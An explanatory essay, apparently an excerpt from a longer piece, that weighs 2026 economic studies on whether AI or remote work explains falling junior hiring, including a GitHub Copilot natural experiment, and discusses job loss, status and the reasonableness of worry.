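In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) think that many researchers have mistaken the effects of remote work for those of AI. A junior analyst who works from home is harder to supervise and learns more slowly, so a firm may prefer to hire somebody who already knows the job. The jobs people can do from home are also largely the ones AI can help with. The rank correlation between occupations' exposure to remote work and their exposure to AI is 0.77.

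Lambert and Schindler studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. When they analysed AI and remote work separately, high occupational exposure to either one was associated with a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires, relative to low exposure. When they included both, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

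Two causes that affect mostly the same jobs are difficult to separate. Lambert and Schindler checked whether errors in measuring AI exposure could have produced their result, and found that the errors would have to be implausibly large. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis as closely as they could on their own data, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. They also found slower growth in exposed jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. The two teams used different data and defined "junior" differently, and neither has shown that the other is wrong. Lambert and Schindler don't rule out large effects of AI, and their evidence stops in 2025.

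Other economists also suspect remote work. David Deming of Harvard says in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that the decline in junior hiring began about six months before ChatGPT's release. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work not AI may be hurting young* (2026) reports economist Joshua Mask's findings that new workers in occupations suited to remote work earn less than other new workers, and that exposure to AI had no consistent negative effect.

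### Graduates in the summer of 2026

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined whether unemployment had risen among people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had finished studying. They used the monthly government survey behind the official American unemployment rate. They compared June to August 2026 with the same months in earlier years, because this group's unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year.

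Unemployment among young US graduates was 7.3 per cent, within the 6.3 to 7.8 per cent range seen since 2022, according to Infobae's *El desempleo de los graduados universitarios en EE. UU. no empeora* (2026). It hadn't risen significantly compared with older graduates or with young people who had no degree. When Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one, the rate was nearly two percentage points higher, but it still hadn't risen significantly in 2026. They found some sign that unemployment was related to how easily people could do a job remotely.

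This finding is compatible with the payroll records. A graduate who works in a shop instead of as a programmer lowers the number of young programmers without raising unemployment. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites a Federal Reserve Bank of New York figure that 42 per cent of recent graduates were underemployed in the spring of 2026, meaning that they had jobs that don't usually require a degree. AI can't account for all of this, because underemployment among graduates was common long before ChatGPT. The survey could also miss a moderate effect, because its data were very noisy once Brynjolfsson and colleagues divided people by age and occupation.

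*Class of 2026*, by the American think tank EPI, reports that unemployment has risen over three years among young people both with and without degrees. EPI takes this as a sign that AI isn't the main cause, since young people without degrees are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI.

Fairlie and Wu warn that graduates in 2027 and later could be more affected if firms keep increasing their use of AI. TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect* reports that the median firm's monthly AI spending per employee had doubled since the end of 2025.

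### Evidence from November 2026

Raymond and Dillon's study comes closest to an experiment. They examined 5,414 large firms that already used GitHub, a service for storing and managing code. In January 2023 GitHub began selling companies Copilot, an AI assistant that helps programmers write code. Large firms find it easiest to buy new software when they review an existing contract, and GitHub had scheduled these reviews before Copilot was available. Firms with earlier reviews therefore tended to get Copilot sooner, for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans.

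A year after their reviews, firms were about 20 percentage points more likely to have bought Copilot than firms that were still waiting, and they were hiring 7.6 per cent fewer technical workers. Since the reviews led only about one additional firm in five to buy Copilot, the effect on those firms must have been several times larger. Raymond and Dillon estimate that Copilot reduced quarterly hiring at these firms by 29 per cent, with a plausible range from a fall of about 61 per cent to a rise of about 9 per cent.

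Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40 per cent at the firms that bought Copilot because of a contract review, while hiring of experienced ones didn't change. There was no detectable increase in technical staff leaving or losing their jobs. A general hiring freeze is an unlikely explanation because hiring of accountants didn't fall, and so is remote work, because a contract review wouldn't have changed where people worked.

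A tool that helps a beginner write code can also help a senior engineer work without the beginner. Firms may therefore not want more beginners, even though earlier experiments found that beginners gain most from AI on individual tasks.

The study has limits. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub. The data end in June 2025, before the more capable agents of 2026, and rejected applicants may have found work at smaller firms. Copilot explains only part of what young programmers experienced. Technical hiring had been falling since March 2022, and at firms that never bought Copilot, the monthly hiring rate fell from 2.7 to 1.8 per cent over three years.

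The study also found that the firms that bought Copilot early had been hiring more people than others before it went on sale. The economist Anders Humlum told NPR, according to Infobae, that the firms spending most on AI subscriptions are the ones hiring most. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show that AI creates jobs, because those firms may have been hiring more anyway.

AI has probably reduced hiring of beginners in jobs that consist mostly of writing code. Nobody has yet run a comparable test for customer service or marketing, so it is unclear how much of Stanford's 19 per cent gap AI explains.

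### Three claims about jobs

"There will be no work", "I will lose my job" and "my work will mean less" are separate claims, though an anxious person may believe all three.

The payroll data doesn't support the claim that there will be no work, since total employment at the firms was still growing in June 2026, but data from 2026 can't refute a claim about 2045. The worked example can't refute it either, because it assumes that people are still needed for 60 per cent of the labour. If AI could do every task more cheaply than people, selling more translations would create no jobs for translators, and the money that customers saved wouldn't create jobs in restaurants. Anyone who expects this would need a reason to think that AI will also take over the new tasks that cheaper production creates. An early sign would be a long fall in total employment while output kept rising. The 71 per cent of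 Americans who told Pew they expected fewer jobs were making a weaker prediction, and many of them may never have imagined a world without work.

The fear that "my job will go" is about one person's job, and total employment is a poor guide to whether that person will lose it or find another. The evidence so far suggests that the danger is greater for job applicants than for people who already have jobs. A 45-year-old software engineer can take some comfort from the steady numbers of experienced staff, but a student about to graduate in computer science can't. Even so, Raymond and Dillon point out that when firms hire less, people with jobs have fewer places to move to and less power to bargain over pay.

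Graduates who can't find work often can't tell whether AI is the reason, since firms rarely explain rejections. Fairlie and Wu quote the investor Marc Andreessen's view that AI has been a scapegoat for downsizing, which Deming's point about timing partly supports. Graduates who correctly see that the market for beginners is bad may still be wrong about the cause.

A worker might also keep her job and salary and still be right that her work will mean less. A translator who used to write her own sentences may now spend the day correcting machine translations. Her employment is unchanged in every dataset mentioned here. If clients now pay mostly for her signature, she may also feel, perhaps rightly, that she has lost the skill that set her apart.

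### What economists don't measure

The studies described above measure jobs, hires, departures and pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed workers, but a worker's standing can fall without a cut in pay. Payroll companies and statistical agencies don't collect data on identity or status, so their absence from these studies doesn't necessarily mean economists think they are unimportant.

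Loss of status is especially easy to miss in economic arguments about jobs because status depends on comparison. If everybody can get a decent translation for free, readers are better off, and an economist would rightly count that as a gain. But the translator's skill impresses people less, even though it is no worse than before, and more jobs for translators would not change that.

Economists could measure some of this. Lambert and Schindler cite research showing that the average worker would give up roughly 8 per cent of their wages to work from home. Researchers could similarly ask translators how much pay they would give up to write their own first drafts. The answers would show how much people value a part of their work, though probably not what it is like to lose it. Therapists and interviewers know more about that. Employment figures wouldn't capture the loss of purpose that Vaile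 Wright described.

### When one person's worry is reasonable

Total employment can hold steady while many people end up worse off, as in the example with 23 translators and 23 restaurant jobs. Whether a person's worry is reasonable depends on how likely she is to lose work and how much the loss would harm her.

Worry about losing work is most reasonable when AI can do the tasks that fill most of a worker's day, customers won't buy much more when the price falls, and the employer can give the remaining tasks to someone more senior. A junior programmer meets at least the first and last of these conditions. An experienced nurse, who might use AI for notes but spends most of the day with patients, probably meets none of them.

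The harm from losing a job varies just as much. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes work by Manning and Aguirre on who would adapt most easily if AI took their jobs. A worker with savings who lives in a large city and has skills that other employers want could probably recover fairly quickly. A 58-year-old in a small town with one large employer might never earn as much again, so a small chance of losing her job could justify more worry than a much larger chance would for the city worker.

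Young people have a further reason to worry. Lambert and Schindler cite research showing that entering the job market at a bad time can do lasting harm to a person's career. They also explain that a firm might underinvest in beginners because it can't be sure how good a beginner will turn out to be, and another firm can hire her once she has proved herself. A graduate can therefore reasonably worry about missing the years in which people learn a profession, even if she expects to find some kind of job.

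A student who reads that AI has opened a 19 per cent gap might give up a computing degree, although the figure isn't her chance of unemployment and nobody knows whether the gap will last until she graduates. She would do better to find out whether employers in her field still train beginners, and to choose courses that teach more than writing routine code. Raymond and Dillon found no clear fall in junior hiring for systems, infrastructure and security engineers, whose jobs involve less coding.
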